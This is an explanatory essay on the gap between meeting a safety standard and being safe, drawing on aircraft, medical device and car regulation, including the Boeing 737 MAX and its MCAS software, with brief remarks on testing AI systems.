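# Preventing Safety Standards From Being Read as Guarantees of Safety

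## What a safety standard says about a product

A safety standard is a written requirement, set by a regulator or an industry body, for how a product must perform or how its maker must develop it. A product that meets the standard is said to comply or conform, and certification is a formal statement of compliance from a regulator, an outside body or the maker. A product can meet every standard that applies to it and still injure people, so certification does not prove that a product is safe, though buyers, courts and makers often treat it as proof. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars have dealt with this gap between compliance and safety for decades, and people who test AI systems now face it too.

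Certifying that a product meets a standard takes several steps, and a shortcut at any of them makes the certificate less reliable. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the steps in order. First, someone chooses the requirements. A laboratory then tests the product, or an inspector or auditor examines it, to produce evidence. Next, a person or body decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. Some schemes add surveillance, which means repeating the checks later, for instance by buying the product in shops and testing it again.

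The final statement covers less than most people suppose. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for this work, it conveys only that the product fulfils the specified requirements, and a specified requirement is a need or expectation "that is stated". Needs that nobody wrote down fall outside it. The assurance also gives no contractual or legal guarantee of itself. (The vocabulary keeps the word "certification" for statements by independent third parties and calls a maker's own statement a "declaration". Ordinary usage is looser.)

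The U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard", and its aviation title provides for "minimum standards required in the interest of safety". A minimum standard sets the least that the law accepts, without implying that meeting it is enough to make a product safe.

### Performance standards and process standards

How much a buyer can learn from a certificate depends partly on the kind of requirement behind it. A performance standard specifies what a product must do in a test. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, the standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test a sample, and the maker may use any material that passes. A design standard might instead require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which would rule out stainless steel even if it withstood the same pressure. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where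 possible because these leave makers free to innovate.

A process standard governs how the maker develops a product, including how it must look for hazards, what records it must keep, and how it must check its own work. Examples are ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, and DO-178C, on aircraft software. An auditor can confirm that a company followed the process without learning how often the product will fail. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, makes this point about rules that require pipeline and offshore oil companies to run safety management systems. Such rules do not require a company to show that it has fewer major accidents. They are based on the presumption that steady attention to hazards makes disasters rarer, which may be impossible to confirm from the data because disasters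 are already rare.

Regulators still have a good reason to use process rules. Some dangers come from interactions specific to one site or design, and a regulator cannot write a test for a danger it does not know about. A process audit covers more than a performance test, which directly measures one narrow result, but the auditor observes only the company's procedures and has to infer from them how safe the product or site is.

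### Safety as an acceptable level of risk

Neither kind of standard can establish that a product carries no risk, and engineers do not use the word "safe" to mean that. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, and safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The guide allows people to consider cost and practicality when judging what is tolerable.

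The definition follows from how design works. A designer can remove some hazards, put guards around others, and warn users about the rest. The guide ranks the measures in that order because guards fail and people ignore instructions. Engineers call the risk that remains after all three residual risk. Suppose ten million households own the same kettle, and each kettle has a one-in-a-million chance per year of badly scalding someone through a fault. The kettles will badly scald about ten people a year, even though a regulator might reasonably call them safe.

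A product can therefore stop counting as safe without changing. Under the guide, drafters should review the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable, so a heater that counted as safe thirty years ago may not today.

Legal definitions of safety also allow some risk. The U.S. Code describes motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury. For medical devices, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the regulator to weigh probable benefit to health against probable injury, so a device with serious dangers can pass if it treats a more dangerous condition.

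Safety also depends on use. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a forum essay about AI, gives the example of a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and the same rod may pass for one application and fail for another. The essay argues that calling something safe means little until somebody has said what would count as unsafe. One reader objected, correctly, that a car with the rod in it is equally safe whether or not a standard for the rod exists, and the author agreed with another reader that some things are safe even if we don't know it. But the standard does change how much anyone can justifiably claim about the rod.

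### Aircraft, medical devices, cars and AI systems

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs by issuing type certificates. Under the U.S. Code, it must issue one when it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the minimum standards. The FAA may run tests itself or require the applicant to run them, and it generally gets involved early in development. These requirements are demanding, but the Boeing 737 MAX had a type certificate when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

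The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and applies stricter controls to riskier ones. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* gives the aim as "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), makers of moderate- and high-risk devices have two main routes to market. In premarket approval, the maker conducts clinical studies and submits the evidence. In the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, the maker seeks a finding of substantial equivalence, which means the new device is sufficiently like one already legally on sale. In the European Union, governments designate private organisations, called notified bodies, to assess many devices.

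No US agency approves the safety of a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the standards, which under the U.S. Code must be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. The maker then declares that its car complies, which is called self-certification. Carnahan and Phelps observe that makers' declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with suitable penalties and ways of removing bad products. A car's failure can do serious harm, so the American system relies heavily on penalties and recalls.

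An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. An evaluator might send a language model several hundred requests for help with a crime and count the refusals, or give it a software task and record whether it stays within its permissions. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on expert case studies from eight fields, concludes that reliable testing requires an exact account of what the test measures, a standard method, and an understanding of how the result should inform decisions. That understanding is especially hard to reach for general-purpose models because, unlike an engineer who chooses a rod knowing the load it has to bear, a model's developer often does not know what people will use the model for.

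### Three ways a compliant product can be unsafe

A compliant product can be unsafe because the standard omits a hazard, because the evidence of compliance is weak or applies only to the test conditions, or because the product or its use changes after approval. To illustrate all three, suppose a standard requires an electric heater to switch off within five seconds of falling over and its cord to survive a strong pull. The heater passes, and the maker prints a compliance mark on the box.

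In one home, a curtain drifts across the heater's air inlet and catches fire. The heater is upright and its cord is sound, but the standard does not cover blocked air inlets. In a second home, the heater topples onto a thick carpet and keeps running. The maker knew that the laboratory always tips heaters onto a bare board, so it chose a cheap switch that needs a hard knock to trip. In a third home, the heater overheats because the maker changed its thermostat supplier a year after the test. A fourth family has a heater with the original thermostat but runs it day and night in a damp greenhouse, a use nobody had in mind when the laboratory tested it.

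Real standards omit hazards for ordinary reasons. Carnahan and Phelps describe a coffee pot whose electrical standard covers the cord but not the heating element. More often, drafters concentrate on one goal and lose sight of others, which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese calls tunnel vision in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Early US air bag tests used only crash dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that met the standard created additional risk for children and smaller adults. Many adults struggled to open child-resistant medicine bottles and then left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning that the caps were meant to reduce. In both cases, regulators wrote a better test only after the problem had become apparent. Waiting for accidents is a poor way to find hazards in a new product, and the ISO/IEC guide on safety aspects warns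 drafters that a short or empty accident record does not necessarily imply a low risk.

Evidence of compliance can be weak without any bad faith. An inspection generally shows only that the items examined, or the batch they came from, meet the requirements. A maker can also design honestly for the test and do no more, which Coglianese likens to teaching to the test: the company meets the letter of the rule as cheaply as it can, which undermines the rule's purpose. Other cases involve fraud. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxide from its diesel cars for seven years, using software that recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions only then. Regulators had some warning, since US authorities had sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines over emissions in 1998, as Coglianese and Nash point out in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Volkswagen's cars passed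 the test without complying with the limits, and a regulator who had only the test results could not have known this.

Better tests can reduce both of these problems. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes that an expert committee regularly update and randomise test scenarios, so that developers cannot over-design a system for specific cases. But no test before sale can cover later changes, so most safety rules for critical systems require makers to track versions and retest when they alter something. Machine learning makes this harder because a model's performance can degrade when its surroundings change, even if the developer has not changed the model.

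### Who takes compliance for safety

Buyers are the most obvious group that may read a safety standard as a guarantee. The ISO/IEC guide states that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It cites no survey, but it recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of calling the floor-covering safe. A buyer who reads a compliance mark as a promise of safety has little reason to ask which hazards the test covered, or whether the tested use resembles how they will use the product at home.

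A court may be tempted to let compliance settle a case without asking whether the maker knew of a danger outside the standard, or could have removed it at reasonable cost. US car law at least rules out compliance as an automatic defense. Under the U.S. Code, compliance with a vehicle standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law under which injured people sue. The British Standards Institution similarly warns in its publications, including BSI (2020), that compliance cannot confer immunity from legal obligations.

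Regulators can misread their own approvals. An agency that treats a pass as final stops checking how the product performs in ordinary use, which is where the evidence of Volkswagen's emissions cheating was. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese argues that performance rules work only when regulators can be sure of the performance, and urges them to plan how they will monitor it once companies begin to exploit the freedom the rules allow.

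A maker's own engineers may do the most damage if they too read a standard as a guarantee of safety. According to the guide, drafters should settle whether the committee that writes the standard must assess the risks, for hazards it already knows, or the maker must, for hazards it identifies in its own product. Where a standard leaves this unclear, engineers can easily assume that the committee has done the work and skip their own search. One commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* accepted that standards, like checklists, reduce incidents, but insisted that having one should not make anyone less vigilant. The commenter suggested the name "AI safety baseline standard" to discourage companies from claiming that a system is safe because it complies. That name might restrain a company's marketing, but someone would still have to look for the hazards the standard missed, and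 engineers are usually best placed to find them before the product hurts someone.

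## How the standards are written and compliance is checked

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars all leave most of the search for hazards to the manufacturer's engineers. They differ in how much of that work anyone else examines before the first sale. The FAA follows an airliner's design for years and the FDA reviews a file on most moderate- and high-risk devices, but no US safety official has to look at a new car model before dealers sell it.

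### Three certificates for an aircraft

The US government began certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The first aircraft certified, in March 1927, was an open-cockpit biplane, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998), a study of the FAA office that does this work. Congress replaced the act in 1938 and again in 1958. The U.S. Code's *General requirements* now requires the FAA to set minimum standards, a duty Congress extended to cybersecurity in 2024. When the FAA writes a standard, it must also consider the airlines' duty to provide service with "the highest possible degree of safety", which is much more than the minimum the statute requires of the aircraft.

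An airliner needs three certificates before it carries passengers. The type certificate covers the design. The production certificate covers the factory, and the FAA issues it after finding that the aircraft built there will conform to the approved design. The airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues it when that aircraft conforms to its type certificate and, after inspection, "is in condition for safe operation".

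Most of the evidence that an aircraft complies comes from its maker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of type certificate*, the applicant submits the design, test reports and computations needed to show compliance. Under the Code's *Type certificate*, the resulting certificate includes the aircraft's operating limitations and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance.

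Until 1994 the statute required an aircraft to be of proper design, construction and performance "for safe operation" before it could receive a type certificate. When Congress reorganised its transport statutes that year, the drafters cut the phrase. According to the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*, they were removing "unnecessary words", so they apparently thought that an aircraft which met the standards was safe enough for the law's purposes. The FAA made a similar inference in September 2025, when it announced that an airworthiness certificate "confirms an aircraft is safe to operate". The inspector finds that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in good condition, but a flaw in that design would be present in every aircraft that matches it.

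In 1984 the Supreme Court barred negligence suits against the government over two aircraft certifications. It reasoned that makers and operators must ensure that an aircraft conforms to the regulations, while the FAA polices compliance, partly by spot checks. In a passage the National Research Council quotes, the Court held that the FAA has a duty to promote safety in air transportation, "not to ensure it".

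### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA also delegates some compliance checks to manufacturers. Federal law allows this, as the FAA's *General ACODA Briefing* explains, and since 2005 the agency has delegated to companies through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. An authorised company sets up a unit of its own employees, who approve designs or issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency, though Boeing pays the employees' salaries.

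Delegation is practical because the people who designed a system usually understand it better than a visiting official can, and the FAA has more work than staff. But supervising the delegates also takes staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) that the agency had no comprehensive way to determine how many people this supervision needed. In 2018, Congress ordered the FAA to create an office dedicated to supervising delegates, and the agency did so the next year, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The FAA is still short of staff in other areas. Behm (2026), testifying to Congress about airline oversight, reported that a shortage of inspectors makes it hard for the agency to complete all its required safety inspections.

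After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress also required airliner makers, regardless of what the FAA has delegated, to give the agency itself the details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. Under the U.S. Code, a maker that knowingly withholds such information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

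The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, because of the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing staff and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that production quality over eight months was comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

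The alternating weeks allowed a fair comparison, which suggests that Boeing's staff are no more lenient than government inspectors at the end of the production line, at least while the FAA is watching closely. Either group could still miss defects. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself in 2023, when one aircraft left Boeing without the bolts meant to hold a door plug in place. The plug blew out in flight in January 2024. The comparison also covers only finished aircraft, whereas the two crashes involved a fault in the approved design.

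### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

To receive a type certificate, an airliner design must meet, among other rules, 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers failures in equipment and systems. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. The regulation sets these limits in words, requiring, for example, that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance on complying with the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), adds numbers. A major failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a hazardous failure, which might kill a small number of people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. For a catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, it is about once in a billion hours.

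The last figure comes from British regulators who were preparing to certify Concorde in the 1960s. They derived it from three estimates:

1. Severe accidents of all kinds happened about once in every million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10 percent of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. The regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so all such failures together should cause at most 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour, or one in 10 million hours.
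3. Checking that total directly would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

None of the three estimates is precise. *AMJ25.1309*, older European guidance that contains the same derivation, says the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be three times what the regulators intended. The starting point was the accident record of the time, so the target required new aircraft to be about as safe as existing ones. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers, on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably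 safe in service.

Even a limit of one in a billion per flight hour leaves some risk across a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause about nine accidents. Most conditions on a real aircraft should be well inside the limit, but a design could meet the limit for every condition and accidents would still be expected across the fleet.

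No flight test lasts anywhere near a billion hours, so engineers reach the figure by analysis. With rare exceptions, the FAA does not allow a single failure to have a catastrophic result, however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore add backups and multiply the probabilities of failure. If each of two pumps has a one-in-30,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 900 million. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire, a leak or the same maintenance mistake on both pumps could disable them at once, and the FAA's guidance calls for separate studies of such shared causes.

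A backup is also useless if it has already failed without anyone noticing. Until 2024, FAA rules did not prevent the certification of an aircraft with a hidden fault that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe. An example in the guidance shows why calculating the combined probability was not enough. A hidden fault arises four times in a million hours, and mechanics check for it only once every 1,000 hours, so by the end of that interval the chance that it is present is about 4 in 1,000. The chance of the second failure during a flight of two and a half hours is 2.5 in 10 million. The combined probability is one in a billion per flight, which is within the target. The design still fails the revised rule, which limits the chance that the hidden fault is present to 1 in 1,000.

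The FAA warns applicants that meeting the one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The figures are not goals for the accident rate, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies with the rule. An engineer who reports only that a system meets the figure has therefore not yet shown that it complies, let alone that the aircraft is safe.

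### Software and DO-178C

The arithmetic requires a failure rate for every part, and engineers have no accepted way to calculate one for software. Pumps wear out at rates engineers can measure, but a mistake in code is there from the start and causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. A complex system may have too many possible conditions to test them all. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", working methods intended to keep mistakes out, which are stricter where a failure would do more harm.

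For software, the FAA accepts the methods in DO-178C, a process standard published in 2011 by RTCA, a US non-profit whose committees include aircraft makers, suppliers and regulators. The team first assesses how severe the effects of a software failure could be, which determines the software's level and how many objectives the team must meet. Level A, for catastrophic effects, has 71 objectives. Level B, for hazardous effects, has 69, level C has 62 and level D has 26. Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. At level A, the team must trace the code back to written requirements, have independent people check much of the work, and run tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

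None of these objectives is a failure rate, and DO-178C cautions against treating a software level as one. When engineers assess a catastrophic failure, they combine calculated failure rates for the hardware with a record that the software team completed the level A tasks. The best argument for this method is that investigators have traced very few accidents to coding errors in airliners with software developed this way. But a team can meet every objective while correctly programming a system that someone else specified badly, so the completed tasks are good evidence about the code but much weaker evidence about whether the aircraft should have had that function at all.

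### Medical devices

Before 1976, the FDA could generally act against a dangerous medical device only after it went on sale. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant that caused serious infections, helped persuade Congress that this was too late. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divided devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines how much the FDA examines it before sale.

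Class I includes elastic bandages and tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general rules, such as those on labelling, record-keeping and registration, but can usually sell them without FDA review. Class II includes most infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids at a controlled rate. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, such as a particular performance test, and most need FDA clearance. Class III is mainly for devices that sustain life or carry serious risks, such as heart valves. These devices normally need full premarket approval.

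For premarket approval, the FDA reviews the maker's studies, normally inspects the factory, and may consult a panel of outside experts. Clearance, the 510(k) route, often needs no new clinical trial, because the maker only has to show substantial equivalence. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average premarket approval and about 20 on a clearance. Those figures are old, but the FDA still asks different questions on the two routes. Since 1997 a third route, De Novo, has been available for new kinds of devices whose risk is too low to justify class III.

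On every route, the FDA mostly reviews tests that the maker has run or paid for, and it relies on the maker to have looked for hazards. Makers usually do this by following ISO 14971, a risk management standard that the National Academies list among the international standards on which many countries base their rules. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, would first list what could go wrong, including an air bubble in the line. It would estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, compare the result with its criteria for acceptable risk, and add a bubble sensor if the risk is too high. It would then estimate the remaining risk, check whether the sensor has created new hazards, and keep reviewing its estimates once hospitals are using the pump.

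ISO 14971 lets each maker decide what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies can both comply while accepting different risks in similar pumps. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to cover both syringes and surgical robots, but a buyer who knows only that a company follows ISO 14971 does not know how much risk the company accepted. European law narrows the choice somewhat by requiring makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

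In the European Union, the maker of a simple class I device can usually declare compliance on its own. The maker of a higher-risk device hires a notified body, which audits the company's quality system and reviews the technical file, or a sample of files for some moderate-risk devices. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate, and the maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the device. The mark is therefore the maker's own claim that the device meets European requirements, backed by a notified body's certificate only where the law requires one.

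The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a notified body stricter than its rivals risks losing customers. Governments supervise these bodies to counter that pressure, but supervision was weak for years. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone until 2010, while holding a certificate from a notified body. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which makers have had to follow since 2021, toughened supervision and made unannounced audits mandatory. The notified bodies then could not handle the workload. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to move to the new rules, so hospitals in 2026 can still buy devices with certificates issued under laws from the 1990s. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

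Since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation for medical device makers has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard on how they manage quality. A voluntary standard written by an international committee is therefore now binding on companies that sell devices in the United States.

### Cars

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The act gave the government only until the end of January 1967 to issue its first standards and required it to base them on existing ones. The first federal rules therefore drew heavily on standards that engineering societies and government purchasing officers had already written.

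Courts have relied on the word "minimum" in the act's definition of a safety standard. In a 2007 case over an injured child, a federal appeals court reasoned that where a regulation creates only a "minimum safety standard", state judges may demand more, according to Duke University's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, a digest of the statute and its case law. State regulators have less freedom, because when a federal standard exists, a state may set its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if it is identical, except for vehicles the state buys for itself. For cars the public buys, the federal minimum is therefore also the most that any US regulator can require for that aspect of performance.

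Under self-certification, the carmaker decides which tests, simulations and calculations it needs, and attaches a label stating that the vehicle conforms to all applicable federal safety standards in effect on the date of manufacture. It must use reasonable care, and it breaks the law if it has reason to know that the label is false. It does not need to send its results to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first. NHTSA later buys a selection of vehicles and equipment and pays laboratories to test them. The United States chose this system, whereas the European Union requires a carmaker to get approval from a national authority before it sells a new model.

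Spot tests give a maker a reason to be careful, but they cover only what NHTSA selects and depend on somebody acting on the result. The same system applies to motorcycle helmets. In 2002 NHTSA tested the small size of a Fulmer helmet, and it failed two parts of the test. According to Duke University, the company did not recall the helmets or inform its customers, and a rider later died of brain injuries in a crash while wearing one of its helmets.

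Federal car standards mostly cover what a laboratory can measure on a finished vehicle, such as stopping distance or the forces on a crash dummy. For electronics and software, carmakers generally use ISO 26262, a voluntary process standard first published in 2011. Engineers rate each possible malfunction by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how well a driver could control the result. Together, these ratings give a level from A to D. Unintended hard braking on a motorway might be rated D, which requires the most rigorous work, while a minor lighting fault might be rated A. (DO-178C uses the reverse order, with A the strictest.) ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures at the higher levels but, like DO-178C, sets none for software.

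No US regulation requires carmakers to follow ISO 26262, though many carmakers require it of their suppliers. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it leaves out those that arise when a system works as designed. For example, a camera system may fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat without malfunctioning. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, and compliance with ISO 26262 alone gives no assurance about them.

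US carmakers still certify their own vehicles in 2026, including self-driving ones. Some federal standards were written for a human driver who needs a gear lever and a clear windscreen. In September 2025, NHTSA announced that it would revise several of these standards for vehicles without manual controls.

### The approval systems side by side

| Product | Who writes the rule | Who checks | When | What the approval document states |
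|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, US | FAA, with advice from industry committees | FAA staff and authorised company employees | Throughout development, then on each finished aircraft | Type certificate: the design meets the listed regulations, within stated operating limits. Airworthiness certificate: this aircraft matches the design and is in condition for safe operation |
| High-risk medical device, US | Congress and FDA | FDA staff, sometimes with outside experts | Before sale | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use |
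| Moderate-risk medical device, US | Congress and FDA | FDA staff, for most devices | Before sale | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| Medical device, EU | EU legislators, with detailed standards from committees | The maker for most class I devices, a notified body for the rest | Before sale, then in regular audits | The device meets the requirements of the EU regulation |
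| Car, US | NHTSA | The maker, then NHTSA in spot tests | Maker before sale, NHTSA afterwards | The vehicle conforms to all federal safety standards in effect when it was made |

Only the airworthiness certificate and the premarket approval contain a direct finding about safety, and both findings are limited. The airworthiness certificate is issued without re-examining the approved design, and the premarket approval gives only "reasonable assurance" of safety for a stated use. The other documents record conformity with a rule or similarity to another product. An earlier or more thorough check makes those statements more likely to be true but does not widen what they cover.

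### Industry committees and slow rules

Regulators need industry's help to write these rules because the companies that make flight-control systems and pacemakers have much of the knowledge about how these products fail. Companies advise on the binding rules and send engineers to the committees that draft standards such as DO-178C and ISO 14971, which regulators then accept as a way to comply. Sometimes existing practice becomes the requirement. For example, the FAA regards current airliners as meeting its target for minor failures if their makers follow commonly accepted industry practice, without requiring a calculation.

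The FAA's notice announcing its latest revision of 25.1309, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), does not show companies using this influence to weaken the rules, though a published notice would be unlikely to reveal such pressure if it had occurred. According to the notice, advisory working groups had recommended stricter treatment of hidden faults, and the FAA largely followed them. When the agency published its draft, almost every organisation that commented asked it to stay closer to the European version, mainly to avoid having to show compliance twice for the same design, and the FAA agreed to much of this.

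Delay was a clearer problem. The general safety criteria that the FAA replaced in 2024 dated from 1970, before airliners had integrated electronic controls. The agency began assigning the problem to working groups in 1992. Their recommendations on hidden faults conflicted, so in 2006 the FAA set up another group to reconcile them, and that group reported in 2010. European regulators adopted its proposals in 2020. The FAA published a draft rule in December 2022 and the final rule in August 2024. The part of that rule on jammed flight controls addresses a recommendation that US accident investigators made in 1999.

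In the meantime, the FAA regulated electronic flight controls through special conditions, which it can write for novel designs. The Code of Federal Regulations requires these conditions to establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. They let the agency respond to one aircraft without waiting decades for a general rule. However, officials first have to recognise that a feature is novel, and separate decisions can leave different systems on an aircraft with inconsistent requirements. An applicant for a type certificate also generally has to meet only the rules in force on the date of application, so an aircraft can be several years behind the current standard when it enters service.

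Voluntary standards are usually quicker to change than regulations, but the National Academies find that neither process is particularly fast, especially when several countries have to agree. Automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors to stop a car before it hits something, went through both processes. Volvo made a low-speed version standard equipment on one model in 2008. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit such systems to nearly all their new cars by 2022, and in 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring them by September 2029. Under that timetable, a company could sell a car without automatic braking in 2028 and truthfully label it as meeting every federal safety standard.

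## Approval carried over from an earlier product

Most new airliners and medical devices are revisions of something already on sale, and US law lets their makers rely on the earlier approval. An aircraft manufacturer can apply to amend an existing type certificate, so that the FAA concentrates on what has changed. A device maker can show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally sold. This saves much work, and it is sensible when the differences are small and the older product has a good record, since engineers can learn more about a wing from millions of flights than from a new analysis.

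Approval carried over from an earlier product depends on that product being safe and on nobody having missed an important difference between the two. Engineers on the Boeing 737 MAX misjudged how a new piece of software would affect the rest of the aircraft. The older products used to support approval of metal-on-metal hip implants included designs that surgeons had already stopped using.

### The Changed Product Rule

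The FAA uses its Changed Product Rule to decide which requirements a revised aircraft must meet. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning. Otherwise, the manufacturer can seek an amended certificate. The changed parts and any areas the change affects must generally meet the rules in force on the date of application. But the manufacturer may use an older version of a rule if the change is not significant, if the area is unaffected, or if meeting the newer version would be impractical or add little to safety.

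Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA found that the changes were significant, so the latest rules were the starting point. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), some of the final requirements dated from 1967, some from 2012 and some from the years between, and Boeing volunteered to meet a few that were newer than its application. About 40 regulations had recorded exceptions.

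One exception covered the system that warns pilots of faults. Since 1982, new airliner designs have commonly had a central display that helps the crew decide which fault to deal with first. The 737 had no such display, and its alerts did not meet the current rule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes an internal presentation from June 2012 in which Boeing planned to seek an exception by arguing that the cost of compliance was out of proportion to the safety improvement. The presentation included a suggestion to get help from the finance staff on "how to structure our cost story". A new alerting system would also have meant more training for pilots who already flew the 737. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument.

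Boeing had commercial reasons to keep the old certificate. In December 2010, Airbus had launched an A320 with more efficient engines, and American Airlines was about to order it in large numbers. One industry analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

### How MCAS grew

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose tend to rise in some conditions, which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

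MCAS originally acted only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers hardly ever experience, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. It activated only when the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were both high. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and to flight without unusual g-forces, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

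After that change, one wrong reading of the angle of attack was enough to set MCAS off. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. The sensors stick out from the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. A Bloomberg analysis cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments, engineers again discussed a false reading and concluded that they did not need to redesign the system.

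Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for a US Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

On the MAX, Boeing relied on the crew to stop a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react, although a test pilot knows which fault is coming. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so Boeing expected the stabiliser to move only 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough for MCAS to use its full 2.5 degrees, and described the result as catastrophic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's timings,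 and traced the three-second figure to a period when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

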